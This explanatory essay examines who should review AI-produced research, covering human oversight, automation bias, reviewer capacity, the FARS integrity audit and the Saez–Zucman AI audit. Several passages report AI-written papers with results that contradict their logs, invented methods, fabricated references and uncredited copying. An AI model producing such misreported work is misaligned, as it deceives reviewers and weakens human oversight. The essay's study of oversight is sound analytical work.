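# Who should review AI-produced research results: human overseers, domain experts and affected communities

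## What is there to review in a research result produced by AI?

Researchers have long asked others to judge their work before anyone builds or acts on it. AI systems now do a good deal of research work. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can search the literature and write and run computer code.

An AI-produced result is a finding, proof, analysis or paper for which an AI system did the main intellectual work, with or without human direction. Review means that someone other than the producer judges the result, before or after it is published or used. This definition doesn't specify who the reviewer should be. A journal might ask specialists in the field, a hospital might ask the staff member responsible for its AI tools, and a town council might ask the residents whose drinking water the result concerns. AI systems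 can also write reviews.

### How much of the work a person directed

In the simplest case, a researcher gives a model a data file and a question, and the model returns a table of results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) puts this at level 1 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At this level, the system does one bounded task, while people define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the output. At level 3, the system chooses and runs its own experiments within limits people set. At level 5, it would also choose the important problems.

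It is harder to say whether a proof is AI-produced when it takes months of guided work. For example, according to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a proof of a singularity in the three-dimensional Euler equations in August 2026. The equations describe the flow of an ideal fluid, and a singularity is a point where the solution breaks down. The pair had worked with several language models for most of a year, using an approach from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The models did much of the work of carrying it out.

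The AI Scientist is a clearer case. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its university partners built it as a chain of language-model programs that carries a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, plots the results and fills in a blank conference template. The first version did this for about $15 a paper, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

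In 2025 the team gave the system the theme of a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop covered the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to work. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the resulting papers. Reviewers assessed 43 papers in all, knowing that some came from an AI system but not which. One of the three, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because it had decided beforehand to withdraw all three.

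Sakana AI has since called the paper "the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". That is partly fair, but the workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, against 32 per cent at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Team members also picked the most promising output at each stage, partly by whether the code correctly carried out the idea, though nobody altered the text or the code. Lu and colleagues answer that the same papers would have appeared without this selection, only among more papers and at greater cost. That is no doubt true, but somebody would then have had to find the good paper among the rest, which is a large part of what review is for.

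A system's level of autonomy does not show how trustworthy its results are. King separates the two, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which classifies uses of AI in information theory, makes a similar distinction. People may thoroughly check a solution that an AI system worked out largely alone, while a paper in careful human prose may contain steps that no one has checked independently. But a lack of human direction can make it harder for reviewers to find out why a choice was made. A researcher who ordered an analysis can usually explain why she left out a group of patients, whereas with a fully automated paper there may be nobody who remembers making that choice.

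### Review, verification and replication

At a journal, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, called referees, who write reports and recommend a decision. The authors revise, sometimes more than once, and the editor decides. This can be slow, and *Nature* received the human-written paper about The AI Scientist on 8 July 2025 but did not accept it until 11 February 2026. Computer science relies more on conferences, which have fixed deadlines. Several reviewers score each paper, and a senior reviewer, called the area chair, reads their reports and recommends acceptance or rejection. Many journals and conferences hide the authors' names from the reviewers so that reputation counts for less.

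In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI-produced proofs much as a journal would. They gave ten research problems, which mathematicians had solved but not published, to four AI systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs built by university teams using publicly available models. Thirty mathematicians refereed the resulting 39 proofs, with two or three referees per proof and random animal names replacing the systems' names. The editors used the referees' reports to rate each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received one of the top two ratings.

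Reviewers mostly read and think, whereas verification means rerunning the work or checking it formally, step by step. How far that is possible depends on the work. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that anyone can execute a program. A numerical calculation can be rerun if its producers kept the code and the software around it. Proof-checking software can test a proof written in a formal language, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's Claude wrote over 11 days. No such test exists for whether a result is new, or for whether an approximation in physics holds in the conditions where someone wants to use it.

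Replication goes further than verification because it repeats the study itself. Rerunning The AI Scientist's code would verify one of its papers, but replicating the paper would require another team to write its own code, run the experiment again and check for the same effect. King asks for this kind of replication, with independent laboratories and independent implementations, because a repeat on the same platform can reproduce the platform's faults along with the finding.

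### Three questions for any review

Any review has to settle whether the result is correct, whether it is new and important in its field, and whether it addresses the right problem for the people concerned. Even in pure mathematics, a result can meet one of these standards and fail another. A machine-checked proof establishes a formal statement under stated assumptions, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that separate evidence is still needed to show that the statement matches the intended mathematics, is new, and matters. Referees faced such a case in the First Proof test, where three of the four systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar problem. Several of the solutions also copied the earlier paper's phrasing, in places line by line, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human author would have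 faced a charge of plagiarism.

Validity is the degree to which a result, or a verdict on it, is correct about its stated subject. Relevance is the degree to which a result answers a question that matters to the people who will use it or be affected by it. Reliability is the degree to which the review process gives the same verdict when other reviewers repeat it.

An invented example shows how they differ. A hospital asks an AI system why so many of its heart-failure patients return within thirty days of going home. The system examines the records of 12,000 patients, all of whom had a check-up scheduled for one week after leaving. Of the 9,000 who attended, 16 per cent returned within thirty days, compared with 28 per cent of the 3,000 who missed it. The system recommends sending patients text-message reminders of the check-up.

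A colleague reruns the code and gets the same figures, so verification has succeeded. The finding is still misleading, because 300 of the patients who missed the check-up were already back in hospital that day. They missed it because they had been readmitted, but the analysis treats them as readmitted because they missed it. Without them, 540 of the remaining 2,700 patients were readmitted, which is 20 per cent, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from twelve percentage points to four.

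Suppose the system corrects this. A cardiologist may now object that earlier studies found the same small gap, so no journal will want the paper, although the hospital may still want to know about the gap in its own patients. Then some of the patients read the recommendation. They explain that they had not forgotten the appointment. The clinic is two bus rides away, which is too far for someone who left hospital a week ago and gets out of breath on the stairs. They would like a nurse to telephone. The corrected analysis is a valid description of who came back, but the reminders it recommends would not help these patients. Among the things that can go wrong in automated science, King lists a statistical analysis that is mathematically correct but answers the wrong question.

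The example also shows why reliability is not enough. Five reviewers who saw only the first version of the paper, and not the records, might all have agreed to pass the 28 per cent figure even though it was wrong.

### Who usually answers which question

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does or concludes. This person, the human overseer, may be the head of a laboratory or an employee with access to the system's code and logs. Institutions tend to rely on the overseer to check that a result is correct, at least in the sense that the system did what its paper reports.

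A domain expert has working knowledge of the field that the result is about. Experts check correctness too, but they are usually the ones who judge whether a result is new and important. Anthropic describes both kinds of review in its account of Claude's attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with the prime numbers. Claude did not settle the hypothesis, but it produced an unplanned side result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two mathematicians employed by Anthropic examined the work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research, while Claude and another employee produced a version for a proof checker. Because the mathematicians worked for Anthropic, their expert review was hardly independent.

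The affected community is the people who will bear the consequences if someone uses the result, whether it is right or wrong. An institution may choose some of them, such as patients or residents, as lay reviewers for their experience of the matter rather than for research training. They are usually expected to judge whether the research addresses the right problem.

People assume this division of labour out of habit, and the hospital example doesn't fit it well. The misclassification of 300 patients is a question of correctness, which would fall to the overseer or the cardiologist. But the first person to notice it might well be a patient who received a letter about a missed appointment while on the ward.

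### More papers than readers

All of these reviewers have limited time, and the supply of papers is growing fast. The clearest figures come from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers researchers post without waiting for a journal. Its moderators, who are volunteer specialists, check that a submission meets scholarly standards and belongs on the site, which falls well short of peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports for arXiv that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions thus roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The papers of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

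On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv had introduced other restrictions in the preceding year, including a one-year ban for researchers who submit careless AI-written work. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who slice one study into several articles. The cap applies only to the submitter, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

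Submissions rose again that month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). We can't tell from this total whether the cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted in October without it. Avasthi (2026) objects in principle that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, and that even rejected papers count towards a submitter's limit. The objection has force, because the cap blocks a careful third paper as well as a careless one. But the shortage of moderators' time was already delaying papers before the cap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of that time that good papers could wait for days or weeks.

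Another response is to choose what to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that maps large collections of AI-produced papers so that people can pick out those that most need close review. Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system, and argue that human experts must still verify the important claims and interpret uncertain evidence. However, the tool relies partly on scores from an AI reviewer, so people may overlook a paper whose main flaw that reviewer missed.

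## What does human oversight of AI research mean, and when does it fail?

People can supervise an AI system's research closely, loosely or hardly at all. In the closest arrangement, usually called human-in-the-loop, the system stops at each step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system keeps going while someone watches and can step in. A human in command sets the aims and limits, lets the system work, and audits the results.

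The hospital study of heart-failure patients might have gone differently under each kind of oversight. An analyst who approved every step would have seen how the system defined a missed check-up before it counted any patients, and might well have asked where those patients were that day. If she had only been watching, the definition would have scrolled past as one line in a long log. If she had set the question on Monday and audited the report on Friday, she would probably have rerun the code and got the same misleading 28 per cent.

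Having a person approve each step gives the best chance of catching that mistake, but the system can then work no faster than that person. FARS, the automated research system whose papers Pal and Mueller mapped, wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. Nobody can approve every step at that pace. Oversight of such a system is therefore mostly an audit at the end, and the auditor may be a referee who has never seen the system run.

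### What European law asks of an overseer

The best-known legal duty of oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

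These duties assume that the overseer has enough time. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, however much there is.

Little of this applies to research. The Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, because its maker sells it for all sorts of tasks, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing or refereeing papers. A laboratory therefore wouldn't breach Article 14 by publishing an AI-produced paper that no person has read. If a hospital built the paper's finding into software that directs treatment, the duty might apply to the software, but not to the paper.

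Under the timetable agreed in May 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Act's high-risk duties, which include Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Testing a referee against four conditions

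In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose a standard that is more useful for research because it doesn't depend on the legal category. Under their standard, an effective overseer needs enough causal power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions can be applied, for example, to a conference referee reviewing an AI-written machine-learning paper.

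A reviewer can recommend rejection, and the area chair will probably take her seriously. But she can't withdraw the preprint, which other people may already be citing, or stop the producers from submitting the same paper to another conference next month.

The overseer does worse on knowledge, because she usually gets only the finished paper and perhaps some code. The full artefact trace (the code, logs, raw data and drafts from the work) would show whether the reported experiment was the system's first attempt or its fortieth. Without it, she has to trust the paper's account of how the work was done. She could question the system, but a fluent explanation composed afterwards may not be the real reason for the original choice.

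Self-control means that an overseer can act on her own judgement when she is tired or under pressure. By the fifth review of the week, a referee may be tempted to paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes. Many evidently do. Naito cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference were fully AI-generated.

A referee may intend only to finish, especially if the conference required her to review papers in order to submit her own. A reviewer can also have plenty of power and knowledge but the wrong incentives, as Anthropic's own mathematicians may have had when they examined Claude's side result.

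An editor can fix the knowledge problem fairly easily by refusing to send an AI-produced paper to referees without its artefact trace. The editor will find it much harder to tell whether a referee was paying attention or wanted to find the mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a conscientious overseer may defer to an automated system. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

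Professionals also follow wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only about 20 per cent when they were wrong. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent. The study compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

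The closest evidence on a research task comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, who randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published social-science results and find errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some had its help, and some gave minimal guidance to an AI system that led the work. The teams without AI found the most major errors, about 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more than the AI-led ones. In a later version of the study, Brodeur and colleagues report that AI assistance did not harm most other outcomes but brought no measurable advantage. The AI reproduced 37 per cent of the results when it worked autonomously.

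Automation bias would explain why the assisted teams found fewer errors, but so would the time they spent writing prompts, and the study didn't measure deference directly. Human researchers also produced the papers, and the AI models were much weaker than those of late 2026. It isn't obvious whether assisted teams would find more errors with better models. The models would catch more themselves, but people check less when errors are rare, and Naito cites research showing that they miss a disproportionate share of those errors.

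### The case against relying on overseers

Some critics think weak oversight can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. Similarly, the label "reviewed by human experts" could make an AI-produced paper seem more credible even if its reviewers had an hour each and no access to the data.

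Elish (2019) focuses more on what happens to the official. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand. In a laboratory, a junior researcher might be in the same position if she puts her name to forty AI-written papers because her supervisor wants them out by the end of the term. If one proves false, the supervisor and the software company can both blame her because she approved it.

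Neither argument shows that institutions should do without people. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its overseers can do their job, and submit both for public review. A journal could produce such evidence by testing its referees. Elish objects to giving someone responsibility without control, so the junior researcher would be in a much better position if she could refuse to sign.

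Another reply is that perfunctory oversight does no harm if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that in fields where errors do serious damage, the absolute number of failures matters, and that number rises whenever output grows faster than the error rate falls. He cites a 2020 paper, based on data that nobody could verify, which led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial of the drug hydroxychloroquine. His arithmetic is right, but he leaves out the true findings that more papers also bring. The balance of harm and benefit will differ between fields such as drug dosing and the history of pottery.

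Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend human checking on the deliberately strong assumption that AI is more accurate than human researchers. They argue that past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new domain, and that confirming it takes a check that doesn't rely entirely on the systems being checked. They also recommend that researchers interpret their results before asking an AI system to do so, because seeing the AI's interpretation first anchors their own. This advice is sensible given the mammography experiment, but, as they admit, nobody can observe whether the researcher's interpretation came before the AI's.

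### When output outruns the reviewers

Suppose a conference wanted three reviews of each of the 166 FARS papers, and each review took four hours. The 498 reviews would take 1,992 hours, nearly five hours for every hour the system ran. FARS finished in about two and a half weeks, and a person working 40 hours a week puts in about 99 hours in that time. The conference would therefore need about twenty full-time reviewers to keep up with one system.

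Naito's condition for adequate review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs for a proper review, and C the reviewers' total time. When V × L exceeds C, some items get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. Reviewers with only a quarter of the time they need, for example, could leave three-quarters of the items unreviewed or spend a quarter of the proper time on each. The best evidence on less thorough review comes from patent offices. When promotion cuts the hours an examiner may spend on each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

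The people in charge may not notice a decline in the quality of review. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, half of which contain a serious error, and its referees catch 60 per cent of these. They catch 30 and miss 20. Submissions then double while the referees' hours stay the same, and hurried reading cuts the detection rate to 30 per cent. The referees now miss 70 bad papers a month, but they still catch 30, so the editor's records look the same as before.

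Recruiting more reviewers helps for a while. If their number stays fixed and the workload grows at a yearly rate g, the workload exceeds their available hours after ln(s)/ln(1+g) years, where s is the ratio of available hours to needed hours at the start. arXiv's submissions have lately grown by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, reviewers who start with 50 per cent more hours than they need will have too few in a little over fourteen months. Doubling their number delays the shortage by only about two years.

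Naito therefore prefers to slow the rate of submissions. His scheme scores each submission by features that anyone can count, such as pages and references, and caps the total load that enters review. Submitters who want to exceed the cap must accept a wait tied to their identity. In simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but the parameters are assumptions, and Naito describes the scheme as a way to gain time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' capacity grows more slowly than the workload, but capacity could grow as fast as output if AI systems could do trustworthy reviews. Naito replies that a person who approves work because an unverified AI checker passed it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

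### Who answers for the work

Journals have dealt with AI mainly through rules on responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including anything an AI system wrote. *Nature* also refuses to list language models as authors, because authorship carries accountability.

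With a rule of this kind, an editor knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, and authors have a reason to check, but the rule doesn't show that they did. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer-science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. All of those papers had named authors and had passed peer review.

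In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni proposed extending personal responsibility to peer reviewers. An AI system could openly check the statistics, code, references and formatting. A human reviewer whose name the editor knows would have to understand and evaluate the central argument, and answer for the recommendation. This improves on a signature because the editor can test the reviewer's understanding by asking for an explanation of the argument. The duty falls on a person because AI systems currently have no reputation to lose and nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members.

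Heidari and Mohseni expect this division of labour to ease the shortage of reviewers. It should save some time, but people would still have to follow the central argument, which is often the slowest part of a review. If mechanical checks took up half of the four hours in the FARS example, the conference would still need ten full-time reviewers. The proposal also allows for results that someone has verified but nobody understands. People may use these, but a paper reporting one would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds.

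### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In autumn 2026 a dispute in economics showed what can happen when nobody answers for an AI-produced result. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, are known for their research on inequality and on taxing the very rich. On 28 October the economist Tyler Cowen linked on his blog to a website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* and thanked an anonymous reader for the work. In his post, Cowen (2026) called for "a radical revaluation of this work" and of the policy arguments connected with it.

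The site describes an audit of 138 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined each paper and recomputed its main numbers, from the original sources where possible. A third AI agent tried to refute every claimed problem, dropped the ones it refuted, looked for others and graded what was left. The final list had 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. Among the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 703 overstated the paper's claim and 19 understated it.

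Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, reports that Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt". Zucman defended the work by saying that other researchers had scrutinised it for years and that its code and data were public. The auditor had published neither, and it was still unclear who the auditor was when Kelkar wrote on 16 November. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who welcomes cheap AI replication and has used it to update a paper of his own, thinks the failure to make the audit replicable is "enough to ignore the exercise". Kelkar, a colleague of the two economists at Berkeley, says nothing has been gained from the affair.

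Pielke is right about the totals, which outsiders cannot reproduce, but some individual claims are easy to check. A July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman estimates that a minimum tax on British fortunes above £100 million would raise £10.41 billion. The tax would charge households the difference between 2 per cent of their wealth and the income tax they already pay, which the paper takes to be 0.2 per cent of wealth. According to the audit, the study that the paper cites puts the figure at 1.2 per cent for fortunes between £100 million and £1 billion, which would cut the revenue to about £8.01 billion. An economist could check this by comparing the two papers, regardless of who wrote the audit. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) notes that the working paper had not been peer reviewed and that the audit's website cites no independent review of the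 audit's findings.

Other entries are closer to disagreements than to errors. One "moderate" problem is that a paper treats corporate tax as falling entirely on shareholders, whereas government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. Economists have argued about this for decades. A specialist would have separated such entries from arithmetic errors, but the published account of the method doesn't mention a specialist.

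The count of 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, also means less than it seems to. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist on a similar exercise by Refine, a research-verification firm. Several AI models flagged 4,158 issues in 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, or about 42 per paper, and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors. Only one in ten of those papers had a grave error. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but long lists of problems are evidently normal.

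The lopsided direction of the errors is harder to dismiss. It may reflect a real slant in the research, but it may also come partly from the method. The adjudicator graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's headline claim, and an error that made the claim too modest would hardly undermine it. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without seeing the instructions the auditor gave the models or running the same audit on economists with other politics.

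Auditors of research can make their work checkable by others. In September 2026 Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, released an open-source program that reruns the calculations behind economics articles. They ran it on 4,452 sets of published code and data, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Other researchers can run the program themselves and direct questions to its named creators. The paper discloses that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

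Openness would not have saved Saez and Zucman the work of replying. If they and their co-authors spent an hour on each of the 2,035 problems, replying would take about a year of full-time work for one person. An anonymous critic with the same AI models could produce another list long before they finished.

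## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

To measure what share of a paper's errors a reviewer catches, researchers need to know how many errors it contains. They therefore use planted-error tests, in which they put known errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report. The best-known tests of human reviewers come from medical journals and used human-written papers.

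### Planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviewers would do better if they did not know the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

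Ten years later Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a larger test at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Over several months they sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

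After the first paper, one group of reviewers had a day of face-to-face training, another worked through a self-taught package, and a control group had no training. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors, averaging 3.25 out of nine compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers, according to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), which rates the evidence as low-certainty. ASAPbio, a group that promotes more open publishing in biology, reports that the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

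In these tests, one reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because someone who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the other eight. But that can't explain the whole shortfall. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection had every reason to list what was wrong, and they found fewer errors than the ones who did. In each paper, fewer than 40 per cent of them spotted the error that reviewers caught most often, which was that the trial had assigned its patients to treatments in a biased way.

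Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had a 29 per cent chance of catching any given error, and worked independently, together they would catch about 5.8 of the nine. The real number is probably lower, since some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of catching each of three easy errors and a 13 per cent chance of catching each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.58, but three reviewers together find only about 4.9, because they often find the same easy ones.

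All of this comes from medical papers, and the catch rate may be quite different for machine learning or mathematics.

### Would another committee agree?

Reviewers who each notice a different third of a paper's faults will often disagree about whether to accept it. The NeurIPS conference organisers tested this in 2014 and 2021 by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

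In 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of the papers, a figure that *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites for comparison with its own reviewers. This is consistent with each committee rejecting "about half" of the papers the other accepted, because conferences reject most submissions and two committees easily agree about many of those. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, which is about half. Committees choosing at random would have accepted only about six of the same papers, rather than 12 or 13, so the reviewers clearly did better than chance.

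The newest figures, for ICLR, come from a model that Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted to five years of public first-round ratings in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They used it to simulate fresh reviewers judging the same papers. In 2023, when the conference reviewed 4,833 papers, the second set of reviewers would have accepted 56 per cent of the papers the first set accepted. For the 2027 conference, with 40,458 papers, the figure is 47 per cent. Choosing at random would give 32 per cent, the acceptance rate the simulation assumes.

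Between 2023 and 2025, fewer papers got clearly high ratings, so more of them bunched around the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, so there is little sign that they had become more tired or careless. In 2027 ICLR also cut its rating scale from six levels to four, and each paper had about three reviews instead of nearly four. In the model, these two changes caused most of that year's decline in accuracy. Going back to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewers' time and raise the share of accepted papers that deserve their place, by the model's standard, from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

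Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' ratings have in common, so an error that every reviewer overlooks does not lower the paper's quality. The figures therefore measure how consistent reviewers are, not how accurate they are. Discussion among reviewers doesn't obviously improve agreement between committees. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

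### The reviews of the FARS papers

The largest body of human reviews of AI-produced papers covers the 166 machine-learning papers from FARS. Analemma, the company that developed the system, advertised for volunteer reviewers on social media. It received 583 applications and picked 88 people based on their research areas, academic standing and experience. Most were PhD students, but all had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Fifty-five of them submitted reviews in March and April 2026.

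The volunteers chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. That left 26 papers with no reviews and 45 with only one. The team discarded two of the 284 reviews it received, one because it duplicated a review of a different paper and the other because it discussed a paper that FARS had not written. The remaining 282 reviews cover 140 papers. Two of the paper's authors, who work for Analemma, are also listed as reviewers.

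The review form followed ICLR's, with ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of two and an acceptance threshold of 6. Tang and colleagues told reviewers not to mark papers down for being short, and to count a well-tested negative result as a contribution. Even so, the mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. About 18 per cent of reviews gave a 6 and none gave a higher rating. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews.

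Unusually, reviewers also had to carry out an integrity audit, checking each paper's claims against its code, experiment logs and raw output for eight kinds of failure. They could mention a problem as an ordinary weakness or formally flag it as a violation, a category meant for cases such as fabrication or hidden manipulation. Tang and colleagues then used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to sort the problems in the reviewers' written comments.

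| Kind of failure | Reviews mentioning it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or hidden bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions between different parts of the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague, overconfident or formulaic reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that contradict the logs or have no source in them | 21 | 16 |
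| References that do not exist or do not support the claim | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| Known results that the paper presents as new | 5 | 1 |

Reviewers raised a formal flag in 47 reviews (16.7 per cent), covering 39 of the 140 papers. They mostly flagged papers they already thought were bad. Reviewers flagged a violation in 43.5 per cent of reviews that gave a score of 0, compared with 2 per cent of those that gave a 6. But every reviewer who gave a 6 also found some weakness in the experiments.

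Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as reviewers at ordinary conferences do. For the 95 papers with several reviews, the ratings were identical in 28 per cent of cases, one step apart in 47 per cent, two steps apart in 20 per cent and three steps apart in 4 per cent. Reviewers were also more confident when they disliked a paper. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6. This makes sense, because one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper, while a reviewer who wants to endorse it has to consider what she might have missed.

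### Why the FARS study has no catch rate

A catch rate is the number of errors found divided by the number present, and nobody knows how many errors the FARS papers contained. Tang and colleagues' data therefore can't support their claim that the audit "reliably" caught the gravest failures. If the 39 flagged papers were the only ones with violations, the reviewers caught them all, but if 78 papers had violations, they caught half, or fewer if some of the flags were mistaken.

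The overlap between reviewers may hint at how many errors they catch. With 47 flags spread over 39 papers, at least 31 papers had only one. Some of these had only one reviewer, but others had a second or third who raised no flag. Either those reviewers missed a violation or the reviewer who raised the flag saw one that wasn't there. A paper on choosing which layers of a language model should attend to the whole text was rated 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer raised integrity concerns. The team later checked the paper and posted it on arXiv without changing its results.

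Reviewers volunteered and chose their own papers, which makes it even harder to estimate how many errors reviewers catch. People who pick papers close to their own work may catch more than an assigned referee would, and people who volunteer for a project like this may be unusually keen on AI research or unusually suspicious of it. Planting errors in AI-produced papers and assigning reviewers at random would give a much better estimate. Researchers already run planted-error tests on AI reviewers.

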